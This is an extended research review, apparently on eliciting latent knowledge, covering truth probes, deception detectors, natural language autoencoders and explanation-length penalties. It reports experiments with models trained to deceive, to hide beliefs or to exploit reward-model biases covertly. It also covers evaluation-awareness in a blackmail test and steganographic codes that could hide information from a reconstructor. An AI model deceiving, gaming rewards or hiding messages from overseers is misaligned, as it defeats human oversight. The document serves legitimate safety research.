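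*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested detectors on names that were not in their training data. Detection got worse on most datasets. A detector of the same general kind, using raw activations, averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, detectors averaged about 0.9 or more on arithmetic but were close to chance on most other subjects. Llama had never properly learned Bob's mistake for some of those subjects, so there was little to detect, but detection was also poor for sentiment and city populations, where it had learned the mistake. The shortcut does not explain why the truth probes succeeded, though, because a name does not indicate whether a sum is correct.

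The truth probes have done better, but their success depends on the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In ally rounds the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those rounds could learn either one, as could a probe trained on Alice. In Gemma 2 9B, rewarded until it deceived the rival every time, such a probe scored 0.006 at the final layer, which means it ranked the rival rounds almost perfectly backwards, by the required answer instead of the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of round, with correct labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations. In the models where the ally-trained probe ranked rounds backwards at the end, it had usually tracked the true bit in earlier layers, which matches the earlier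 result on quirky models.

One experiment reproduces the tie between translator and simulator almost exactly. Jayabahu compared two probes of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on ally rounds under the prompt being tested and the other under a different prompt. Neither made a mistake on held-out ally rounds, so a developer with only those rounds could not have known which probe to trust. On the same rival rounds, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

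Training on both kinds of round solves this, but it requires correct labels for cases where the model deceives, which developers lack in ELK. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy. In a version where Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of round stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. That looks more like the model computing the bit, although no model deceived reliably in this version.

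Generalization from easy to hard questions looks weaker than it did in 2023. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers. They then tested it on judging solutions to math word problems, alongside CCS and other methods that use no labels. When they added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most salient in the model's activations, and that a character's opinion is more salient than punctuation.

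A second test used politicians' statements and other claims from a fact-checking site. The prompt asked whether each was factually correct, but nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. This weakens the encouraging finding that CCS and CRC rarely copied Bob's answers. Opinions can evidently mislead them when nothing ties the answer to the truth. Combining methods that use no labels with easy labeled questions, or pooling many probes, helped only sometimes.

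*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests an extreme case, in which the "better" of two poems is the one that mentions the sun, but the model isn't told this. The paper's method, which looks for labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model, did no better than guessing because nothing in the model favored that preference over any other.

### How natural is a planted error?

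Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, which the models apply when his name is in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues expect that in practice there may be no sign in the prompt of whether an answer is reliable. They also changed the models only slightly, by training a small set of added weights, which may have left the models' original way of computing the correct answer intact. When they updated all the weights, the average share recovered fell only from 56% to 53%, so the small change does not seem to be the main reason for the good results.

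The choice of reporter matters more. A linear probe can't work out what Bob would say, so it can report his answer only if the model has already computed it in the layer the probe reads. If the model computes the truth first and Bob's answer later, a probe on a middle layer can find only the truth. A reporter the size of a language model could work out a person's answer from any layer, so the success of linear probes is little evidence that such a reporter would report the truth.

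A model trained to say something false may no longer represent the truth. For example, a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might just learn the phrase. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

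Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. Detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% when the original models were told to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained models. Guessing would give 50%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

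Falsehoods that nobody planted for an experiment give a different result. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects their Chinese developers trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the model to judge its own answers detected these falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well as this self-judgment. The subject matter may explain the contrast with the Qwen models that hid a belief. The censored answers concern facts about the world, as did the probes' training statements, whereas the other models lied about themselves and what they knew of the user. Even censorship is a poor match for a human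 simulator, because the developers wanted the false answers and were not fooled by them.

### Concepts people already have

None of these experiments tests ontology mismatch, because sums, hemispheres and secret bits are human concepts and the planted errors are rules that a person wrote. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models generally cannot produce output that people would find hard to evaluate. When a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, translation takes one weight per activation, so the counterexamples about enormous dictionaries do not apply.

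Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers using positions on circles, a method few people would have guessed. A probe can still classify a sum as correct or incorrect without decoding the circles if the model also represents whether the sum is correct. A predictor trained on camera footage would be less likely to represent correctness than a language model, which learns from text in which people often call things true or false.

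A harder test needs a task that models do better than people and whose answers researchers can look up. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model reads two blog posts and predicts which one a man wrote. Models are far better at this than people, and the blogs' records supply the correct answers. The model may well rely on cues that no reader would notice. But anyone can understand the question, so although the test covers knowledge that people lack, it doesn't cover concepts they don't have.

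## Rewarding explanations from which a model's internal state can be rebuilt

Mallen and colleagues could score their probes only because they knew the correct answers. In the ELK prize contest, the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to 16 entries that do without known answers and get a training signal from a second AI. No other strategy won as many prizes. The second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform some task, and the reporter earns a reward if they help. In most of these entries, the task is to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it is to predict later observations, tamper with the sensors or defend them.

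A plain human simulator should do badly at this, because its answers don't distinguish between states that produce the same footage. The random-seed reporter, which uses the activations to pick a story that fits the footage, might fail too, because recovering the activations from the story may take far more computation than a small second AI can do.

### Why not reward usefulness to a person?

Rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video would favor the simulator. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing a recording of it. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, so a person who doesn't know about the recording expects an empty pedestal. The simulator has already looked at the predicted footage, so it reports whatever would lead a person to expect that footage, namely that the diamond is there, and the person predicts the video correctly.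 The simulator needs more computation to consider all the footage, but penalizing computation brings back the problem of the competent robber, whose tampering succeeds before the theft.

Another strategy lets the predictor use a model of human reasoning as a tool. The predictor runs partway, and the reporter translates its state into the human's model of the world. A separate AI then reasons within that model, possibly better than any person could. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor finishes its forecast. Direct translation might save the predictor some computation, but a human simulator would save none because it has to do the human's reasoning itself before it can produce a translation.

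But a false description could save more. If the predictor needs the result of some calculation, the reporter can describe a world where a computer in the corner is running it and the output determines what happens next. The human-style AI will then spend its time on the calculation, and its picture of the world will have almost nothing to do with the vault. A less extreme cheat is to describe what additional, imaginary cameras would show. Such a description is accurate and useful throughout training, but it fails when a thief does something that would fool the imaginary cameras too.

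### Codes in the answers

A second AI can also learn a code that hides information in a text behind its ordinary meaning. Using such a code is called *steganography*. If the reporter can phrase each answer in four equivalent ways, its choice of phrasing can carry two bits. Ten answers can then carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million states. The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions people are unsure about. If thieves tamper with the camera in 5% of runs, a true yes-or-no answer about tampering carries 0.29 bits on average, while an answer chosen to fit a code can carry a full bit.

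The Alignment Research Center thinks such channels essentially always exist, so it gave only an honorable mention to entries that these channels defeated. Some entrants proposed removing everything from an answer except its meaning, or asking only questions with few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately.

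In the harder counterexample, the reporter encodes its message in its choice among coherent stories that fit the footage. For example, it could vary events on the far side of the moon, because nothing else in the story depends on them. Developers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered at all. The reporter would answer that question in whichever way transmits the most information. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation. It treated the possibility that it could as a further pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to entries that only this counterexample defeated.

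### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for language models with a closely similar objective, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together. The *verbalizer* (the reporter) writes an explanation of an activation, and the *reconstructor* (the second AI) rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone. Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, and found that the descriptions were often plausible but left out a great deal and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

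Each activation *h* comes from one layer of the predictor at one token, which is a word or part of a word. The layer is usually about two thirds of the way through. The verbalizer is a copy of the predictor with a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and it receives *h* in the position where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the predictor's layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction, AR(*z*). Training minimizes

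*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over many activations and explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

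This loss does not require *z* to be readable or related to the meaning of *h*. An untrained copy of the predictor has never received an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the shortened texts. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

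From then on, training uses no summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes several explanations for every activation in a batch. The reconstructor takes one step of gradient descent toward rebuilding the activations from them. In parallel, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of explanation that earned a high reward, where the reward is the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a penalty,

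β *D*_KL(AV ‖ AV_init),

where AV is the verbalizer's current probability distribution over texts and AV_init is the one it had after the warm start. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the explanations fluent.

The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, training raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. In later experiments with Qwen3 8B, a length penalty shortened explanations by about 40% with a fairly small loss of FVE (*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*).

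Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a reader could use the explanations to answer five kinds of question with known answers. Performance improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus on a classification task.

### What the warm start builds in

Opus 4.5 writes the summaries without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt it to give the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what that model must be "thinking about". Opus therefore infers what the model is thinking from the visible text, as a human simulator would. The verbalizer learns to reproduce these inferences, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt steers Opus's answers and introduces unknown biases,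 which they did not study carefully. But in some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose.

The explanations keep the form of the summaries after training. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an analysis of Gemma 3 12B, found that almost all the explanations its author read had the same three parts. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third describes the last token, which the summary prompt also asks for at the end. Removing the third part increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the first two together.

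*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the content survives too by altering the summaries and training NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, 12% of the total. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that did not help the reconstructor took space from more useful ones.

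Reinforcement learning was much worse at removing falsehoods. In a third experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model later judged whether the claims in the NLA's explanations were true of the text.

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
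| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, though hardly any of its claims were true. One reason is that Claude's false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which gives the reconstructor a lot of information. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. That would resemble the Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample, in which the choice of false story encodes the information.

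The experiment shows that training for reconstruction can leave false descriptions in place if they carry enough information. Any accuracy the ordinary explanations had seems to have come mostly from the summaries, and training reduced it. An NLA for a larger model might behave differently, since Qwen2.5 7B is small and even the ordinary NLA was usually wrong about the text.

Explanations can still contain things that a summarizer would have no reason to guess. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The first apparent clue was the word "vodka", but when the researchers changed it to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other languages. They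 therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

### Tests for a hidden code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography by rewriting explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. Rewriting an explanation would destroy information hidden in its wording or in the order of its points. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating the text into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the explanation to make it coherent and condensing it to two or three sentences each lowered FVE substantially, and their effect may have increased late in training. But these two changes also remove information that the text states openly, such as claims that contradict each other, so the larger drops are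 not clear evidence of steganography.

These tests address the Alignment Research Center's first counterexample but not the harder one. If the verbalizer mentions a Korean king whenever the activation has some unrelated property, a French translation of the explanation will still mention the king. Such a code could develop easily, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the same model and share its associations. A test for it would have to compare the explanation's meaning with something other than the reconstructor's output.

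### Editing an explanation to change what the model does

One such comparison is with the predictor's behavior. If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation and rebuilding the activation from it should change the model's behavior predictably.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two activations, and they added the difference between these, Δ, to the model's real activation at the line break:

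*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test replaced the direction of the original activation with that of the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's plan for the rhyme, the swap consistently produced "mouse".

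The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the change may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the system prompt. They averaged the resulting Δ over five explanations and added the average to the activation at that token. Odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

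The edited words don't name any number the model could give, so the model seems to have responded to their meaning. But small changes to the prompt strongly affect how often Opus gives an even number, and the experiment does not seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for things a model represents but does not mention, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the model did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

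Because nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of them. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

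The first comparison was between evaluations and real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic use for training.

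Next, the researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several of the differences were within the noise.

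The measure is useful for comparisons, but it doesn't give the probability that a model suspects a test. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 random tokens from a long response usually miss the relevant passage.

Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the model could then reason about the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed earlier. A deceptive model could also lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is less able to make new inferences because it sees only one activation, and that it may be more honest because its training rewards a complete account.

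The results show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the results do not establish what the model believes. What differs could represent how artificial the prompt seems, or that the prompt looks like a benchmark, and still respond in the same way to all three changes. A benchmark's format is a less likely explanation for the second result, because the two prompts were matched. But the added vector may represent testing as a topic rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

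### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator discover a motive that a model hides. The predictor was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that described 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, without revealing that it was doing so.

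The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, in some runs, read NLA explanations or search the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model had odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools (Anthropic). NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first-stage documents. Those agents quickly found the Oxford study by searching for "reward model".

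The texts used to train the NLA did not include the fictional study, but its explanations sometimes named it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that NLA training elicits the model's latent knowledge. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had learned about the study too. It may have picked up only a hint of chocolate from the activation and recalled the study from its own weights. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy's knowledge is also the model's, but it matters more to one who wants to know what the model was computing when it suggested the chocolate.

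One result suggests that the activation does affect the explanation. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned the model's specific biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were relying only on what it had already learned, the choice of layer should matter less.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Their argument has four premises:

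1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, meaning one that picks it out from other activations. It does not need to know what the activation does.
3. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.

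It follows that a high score shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation faithfully.

Their example is an explanation with two clauses: that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor uses only the first clause, removing the second would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, its score depends on where it moves the rebuilt activation, so a false clause that moves it to the same place would score just as well.

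Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, this test could have exposed the mistake.

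The first two premises describe how the method works, and the fourth is a definition. The third is true in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often a false description scores as well as a true one. The reconstructor is a language model that starts with the ordinary meanings of words, so it will probably produce different activations from texts about bad news and social class. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, deleting a true claim about the input text increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one.

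Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this result from a score that rewarded closeness instead of truth, because true claims about a text are usually the closest. They add that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the test did not cover claims about what an activation does. The false-summary experiment on Qwen supports them. An NLA scored almost as well as an ordinary one even though nearly all its claims about the text were false, and claims about the text ought to be easier to get right than claims about what an activation does.

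The steering experiments are the best evidence against a private code between the two halves of the NLA. Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstruction in a direction that made the model act as if even numbers were less attractive, which matches the change in wording. A private code would be unlikely to have that effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that words describing an activation's role can move the reconstruction, but they point out that only a test of the model's behavior showed that the movement had the right effect. The score would have been as high for any other word that led to the same activation.

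They also suggest a weaker reading of the experiment, in which the added vector simply encodes that even numbers are penalized and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying so. This seems right. The vector could have the same effect whether or not the original activation represented a reward, so the result is better evidence that the reconstructor can turn English into activations the model can use than that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. The stricter rhyme test comes closer to checking the verbalizer, because the model has to continue from an activation rebuilt from the explanation. That test succeeded in Haiku 3.5 but failed in Opus 4.6.

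Šekrst and Geld's definition of faithfulness is also narrow, since it covers only what an activation does, not what it represents. Good reconstruction is some evidence that an activation represents a rabbit, provided the reconstructor uses "rabbit" in its ordinary sense. It is much weaker evidence that the model plans to end the line with "rabbit" or believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and testing these by other means, as they did in their case studies, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld object that such tests are least available for production models, where NLAs are most needed. Nobody knows in advance whether a production model has a hidden goal, so there is no known answer to compare with the explanation.

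Even then, an explanation may imply something about the model's behavior that researchers can test. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the clause that describes an activation's role, then rebuilding the activation from the edited explanation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score provides no support for the clause. If it does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. This test has the same weakness as the reward experiment, because the model may respond to the addition regardless of what was there before. Šekrst and Geld also mention ablation, which removes the activation's contribution instead. If the model is softening bad news because of that activation, it should become blunter without it.

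## Penalizing the length of explanations

If the reconstructor doesn't use a clause in an explanation, training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for including it, even when the clause is false. A penalty on every token would favor explanations that leave such clauses out.

Tao Lin proposed penalizing the length of an explanation of why the reporter's computation produces the answers it does. The reporter doesn't write this explanation, which can be much longer than the reporter's answer. For example, a human simulator can answer "yes" in one word, but an explanation of how it got there has to cover everything it did with the footage.

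### Explaining why a reporter works

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) gives a one-sentence description of Lin's idea, which is to use the length of the shortest interpretability explanation of a model's behavior as a training loss for ELK. Models with shorter explanations should be less likely to contain human simulations, or developers should at least be able to tell when a model contains one. In the notation of the other penalties, *R* is the length of the shortest explanation *E* of what the reporter does.

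The argument for this exists only as a rough sketch:

1. The direct translator answers correctly because it finds the predictor's concept of some fact, such as where the diamond is, and outputs it.
2. Any other reporter that answers correctly also uses that concept, and then does something more with it, such as working out what a person would believe.
3. An explanation of the other reporter therefore contains the whole explanation of the translator, plus an account of the extra step.
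4. The other reporter gets the larger penalty, so training prefers the translator.

Premise 2 is the weak one. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. For most facts, it can do this without using the predictor's concept of the fact, so its explanation is completely different and may be shorter. The premise fits better with the reporter that stops as soon as it finds a good argument about either the diamond or a person's beliefs, because that reporter does locate the diamond in the predictor.

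Which reporter the penalty favors also depends heavily on what the explanation has to explain. Suppose developers want to know why the reporter's answers match the training labels. For the simulator, the explanation is short because the simulator and the labeler made the same inference from the same footage. For the translator, it has to cover why two different inferences, the predictor's and the labeler's, agree, which means tracing both back to the diamond. The penalty would then favor the simulator.

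If developers instead want to know why the answers are true, the simulator's explanation must also refer to the diamond and state that people interpret easy footage correctly. This longer explanation suits the argument better. But it requires a formal statement of what makes an answer true in terms of the predictor's activations, and anyone who had such a statement could use it to train the translator directly.

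### Explanation length, program length and running time

A natural suspicion is that this is just the penalty on size or running time again. A few small programs show that it isn't.

| Program | Program length | Running time | Shortest explanation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the whole numbers from 1 to a billion in a loop | Short | Long | Short |
| Compute the SHA-512 hash of the first 2,000 primes | Short | Moderate | Probably the whole computation |
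| Count the primes below a large number | Short | Long | A proof, much longer than the program |
| A large circuit whose output one input almost always decides | Long | Long | Short |

The loop has an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. After *k* steps, the total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it, so the final total is 500,000,000,500,000,000. An argument of the same length would work for a trillion steps.

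A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no such shortcut is likely to exist. A few lines of code compute the hash, but explaining why it begins with one digit rather than another probably requires writing out the entire calculation, so here the length of the explanation does follow the running time.

The length of an explanation can differ from program length, as with the frequency of prime numbers. The axioms of arithmetic are short, and they determine how common primes are (near a large number *N*, about one in every ln *N*). But the axioms alone don't explain that frequency. A proof does, and it has to include the axioms and a good deal more.

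Some of the old counterexamples still seem to apply to the new penalty. When the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, the translator needs a long dictionary. An explanation of why the translator is right has to justify the dictionary's entries, so it will also be long.

Obfuscation causes a different problem, because developers can only penalize the length of the shortest explanation they can find. The shortest explanation of an obfuscated simulator might be the plain simulator, the key used to scramble it, and a proof that scrambling leaves the outputs unchanged. This is hardly longer than an explanation of the plain simulator, but someone without the key might never find it. The penalty could therefore be too large for an obfuscated simulator, which is welcome, but also for a translator that happens to be hard to explain.

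### Compact proofs

To include explanation length in a loss, developers have to decide what counts as an explanation, how to check one, and how much of the model's behavior it must cover. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) answers all three questions for very small networks by turning explanations into proofs.

Their theorems have the form

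E[*f*(label, *M*(input))] ≥ *b*,

where *M* is the network, *f* scores its output and *b* is a guaranteed minimum for the average score. A proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that reads the network's weights and outputs *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that *C* never outputs more than the true score, whichever network it receives. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the computation *C* needs. Closeness of *b* to the true score measures how much the proof covers.

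An empty proof guarantees nothing, while a proof in which *C* runs the network on every possible input gives the exact score but is enormously long. Understanding how the network works makes proofs between these extremes possible.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copying whatever they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees.

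| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

Splitting the network into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, because the account of attention and copying it relies on doesn't exactly match what the network does. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs require more understanding of the mechanism. They also found some evidence that a more faithful account gives a better guarantee at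 a given proof length.

This supports the idea that proof length measures something real about an explanation. It supports Lin's proposal less strongly, because Gross and colleagues compared many proofs about networks that work in much the same way, whereas Lin's penalty would compare the best proofs about two reporters that work differently.

Proofs are attractive as a training signal because a proof strategy's guarantee holds for any weights, so training can't make the strategy wrong about its own theorem. Nanda doubted that interpretability tools would still work as part of the loss, since training might find networks that pass a tool's test without having the property it is meant to detect. Others in the same discussion thought a tool in the loss could steer training away from deceptive models before any of them became good enough to evade it. With proofs, developers could fix a short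 strategy, recompute *b* as the weights change, and reward reporters with a high *b*.

But the theorem would be about agreement with the labels, and a simulator also agrees with them on easy footage. Gross and colleagues also need a formal description of the inputs. That is easy for sequences of four numbers, but no formula describes all the footage a vault's cameras might record. *C* could instead average over a fixed set of recorded videos, but the theorem would then cover only those videos.

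*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal account of a network, regardless of how researchers found it. The method rewards accuracy and simplicity, since an inaccurate account gives a loose guarantee and a complicated one gives a long proof.

### When the leftovers add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless error. Any account of a network leaves out small contributions that look like noise. Someone writing a proof must assume that these take whatever values hurt performance most.

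Suppose each of a network's 100 components adds an unexplained error of up to 0.1, and the network gives the right answer as long as the total error stays below 2. In the worst case the errors add up to 10, so the proof cannot guarantee the right answer. If the errors are unrelated and as often positive as negative, the total is typically around 1 and the network is usually right.

The Alignment Research Center has worked on *heuristic arguments*, which would allow the second kind of reasoning. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity instead of bounding it. It treats the parts of a calculation as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and each connection revises the estimate. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, but it might be far shorter because it doesn't have to rule out every unlikely way the unexplained parts could combine to change the result. For ELK, the Center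 hoped to use such arguments to notice when a diamond appears safe on the screen for a different reason than usual.

In 2025 the Center settled on a more specific goal: estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases, and wrote that the largest one it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. A reporter built from a language model would be vastly larger. Until explanations can be found for models that large, nobody can compute the length of the shortest one and penalize it in a loss.

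### Charging a verbalizer by the token

The length of a written explanation is easy to measure. For a natural language autoencoder, the penalized reward is

*r*(*h*, *z*) − λ|*z*|,
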